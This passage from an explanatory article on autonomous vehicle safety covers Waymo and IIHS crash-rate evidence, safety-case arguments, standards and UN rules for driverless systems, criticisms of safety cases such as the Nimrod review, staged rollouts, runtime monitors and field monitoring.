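Both studies could be right about San Francisco and Austin despite the large differences, since they counted different crashes over different periods. The Austin sample in the IIHS study was also small. Across all its cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as Waymo found. But the IIHS result is not wholly independent, because both the mileage and the crash reports came from Waymo. Waymo is the only operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than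 people* (2026), so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. It does not establish whether they have had fewer fatal crashes. Waymo's total mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation assumed one unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo's total combines miles from all its software releases, and the company acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

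A fleet's average crash rate can also look good when one software release is much worse than the rest. Suppose cars running one release drove 10 million miles with ten times the fleet's usual rate of serious crashes. They would have about one such crash, and the fleet's combined rate would remain far below that of human drivers. Waymo's school bus fault came with a new release.

New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area, where human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet with the human crash rate would have no such crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The figures for Phoenix make a good result in Atlanta more believable, but only to the extent that driving in the two cities is similar. None of Waymo's five cities has much snow, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

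The comparison is also with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. For some collision-avoidance tests, Waymo uses a stricter reference, a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A one-off machine such as a planetary rover cannot have a fleet record, so its developers have to rely almost entirely on other kinds of evidence, as carmakers do before their first release.

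### Putting the evidence into one argument

In a safety case, developers state a claim about the whole system, divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. For the delivery vehicle, one claim might be that it will stop for a person who steps off the kerb, on streets with a 30 km/h limit, in daylight and without snow. Each of the four methods could provide evidence for part of that claim.

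| Smaller claim | Evidence | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover everyone who may step into the road | Manual review of requirements and labelling instructions | The reviewers thought of every important group |
| The detector reports a visible person within half a second | Component tests, with separate results for each group and condition | The test images resemble the real streets |
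| The planner brakes for every reported person in its path | Model checking | The code behaves like the model |
| The complete vehicle stops in time | Simulation, with some passes and failures repeated on a track | The simulator is right about the passes nobody repeated |

Developers must also explain why the smaller claims together are enough. One of the main benefits of writing this argument down is finding gaps on paper. For example, at 30 km/h, the vehicle travels 4.2 metres in the half second before it detects someone and, braking at 6 m/s², another 5.8 metres before it stops. Every claim in the table could therefore be true and the vehicle would still hit a person who steps out 7 metres ahead. The developers would have to narrow the claim, speed up detection, or make the vehicle slow to about 24 km/h beside parked vans.

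Deciding how confident to be in the result is harder. If each of the four smaller claims had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%. But the claims are not independent, because the same group of pedestrians could be missing from the requirements, the test images and the simulator. Troubitsyna and colleagues list how to combine confidence across a safety case as an unsolved problem. They also found that some researchers want to calculate with the argument's structure, while others see it mainly as a way for people to communicate.

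A safety case can at least show what an update affects. Retraining the detector puts the second and fourth claims in doubt, but the proof about the planner still holds if the planner's code has not changed. The team can then repeat only the affected work.

### What do standards and regulators ask for?

The main documents require developers to justify their decisions but mostly don't specify how low the failure rate must be. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, including claims about design decisions and test procedures.

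ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour by road vehicles in which nothing has broken. For example, a working camera and a correctly installed detector may miss a person in a dark coat. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and reduce the risk. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the standard gives no guidance on how much risk may remain. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, manage its data and argue that the component meets those requirements.

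The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules don't cover driver-assistance systems (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, which is the company's set of procedures for finding and handling risks. These procedures must be audited and cover the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026). An official who presented the draft rules in March said they rely more on safety cases, safety management systems and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

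There are two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Countries that apply the UN Regulation can recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. That route matters for the United States, which does not take part in the UN Regulation's approval system. Guidance on interpreting both texts was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

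The draft regulation that a UN working party approved in January required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Waymo's crash figures use a less demanding comparison, with average drivers. The seminar's participants thought a competent and careful reference driver might help investigators judge a crash afterwards, but doubted that anyone could build a complete model of one to use before release.

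In aviation, the European regulator EASA has developed the idea of learning assurance, which requires developers to show that their data cover the intended operating conditions, control the training process, and check that the trained network still behaves correctly on the aircraft's computer. The second version of its guidance, from March 2024, covers only systems that assist or work with a person, not a drone that makes all its own decisions. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for learned components in aircraft.

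| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | Published; third edition in 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step short of a full standard |
| UN rules on automated driving | Driverless road vehicles | Adopted in June 2026 |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Second version in 2024; consultation on more formal guidance opened in November 2025 |
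| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft | Still a draft in late 2025 |

Participants from aviation and other fields thought one practical approach was to surround a learned component with conventional ones that limit what it can do, though they accepted that this gives up much of the benefit of learning. They also suggested gaining experience with learned components first in functions whose failure would do little harm.

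### Can a developer argue for anything?

A company that has already decided to release a vehicle can look for evidence that supports the decision and arrange it into a convincing argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases on these grounds. She argues that engineers who set out to show a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

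The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the safety case had failed to recognise the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a general belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined their work.

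Developers have even more choice when a system has learned components. They can choose the test images, the simulator, the confidence level and which groups to report separately. None of the nine driving companies in the interview study had a single threshold for release. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that some companies treat standards as checklists, and that the engineers and corporate representatives on the committees that write them have conflicting interests.

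Defenders of safety cases can reply that a fixed test is easy to manipulate too. If a regulator published 500 scenarios, developers would tune their vehicles to pass them. The assumptions in a written argument are at least visible, so an independent assessor can ask why the test images include no wheelchair users or why nobody repeated the simulated passes. Before they see the results, developers can also set their criteria and state what evidence would make them withdraw a claim.

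This reply is convincing only if the assessor can see the data, knows enough to challenge it, and can delay a release. The Nimrod case also had outside reviewers. Outsiders could judge a company's process partly by whether it has ever stopped a release that managers wanted, but companies seldom publish that information.

### What is left to operation?

Because some doubt always remains at release, developers limit how much harm a mistake can do and try to notice it early. In a staged release, they install new software on a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and an update introduces a fault that causes a dangerous event every 100,000 miles. Installing the update on every vehicle would lead to about 40 events in the first week. Installing it on a tenth of the vehicles would lead to about four, with a 98% chance of at least one. If the fault caused an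 event only every 10 million miles, the chance of seeing one in the first week of the smaller release would be 4%.

Staged deployment also works only if someone recognises the events. Waymo's first known school bus event came about a week after broad deployment began. Such a fault may appear only with more vehicles, on different streets or at the right time of day.

Runtime monitors check the vehicle while it drives. Some flag implausible changes, such as a pedestrian who is present in ten camera frames and missing from the eleventh. The vehicle can then drive for a moment as if the person were still there, which would prevent some of the harm from short runs of missed detections. Others flag unfamiliar objects or signs that the vehicle has left its operational design domain.

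Monitors meant to detect unfamiliar objects can miss them because of the way networks learn, according to the National Academies. A network represents only the features it needs for its training task. If it learned to tell people from cars, it may not represent what makes a horse and rider different from a pedestrian, so the monitor would have no basis for raising an alarm. More varied training data helps but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect every unfamiliar object.

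False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If the delivery vehicle meets something truly unfamiliar every 1,000 kilometres and its monitor raises a false alarm every 10 kilometres, only about one alarm in 100 is real. A vehicle that stopped for every alarm would stop too often to be useful, and its operator would soon want to make the monitor less sensitive. Frequent alarms are easier to tolerate if the vehicle does something milder than stopping. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach, since its cameras may recognise the object from closer up.

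When the outputs of a monitor and a learned component conflict, designers also need a rule for which one the vehicle follows. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe this as an open problem, because always following the monitor may restrict the vehicle too much.

Engineers use field monitoring to find patterns across the whole fleet. It is most useful when they connect each measurement to a claim in the safety case. For example, if the claim is that the detector reports people within half a second, they could record how often a person first appears on the vehicle's list at a distance so short that it implies the detector took longer. An increase would contradict the claim before anyone was hurt. The vehicle can't record a person it never detects, so engineers also need another source, such as a second sensor or people who review video samples.

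Regulators also depend on field data. IIHS considers the American reporting system too weak for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports. Of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged only 22% serious enough for a driver to report to the police. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so a regulator that sees more crashes can't tell from those reports whether the cars have become more dangerous or there are just more of them.
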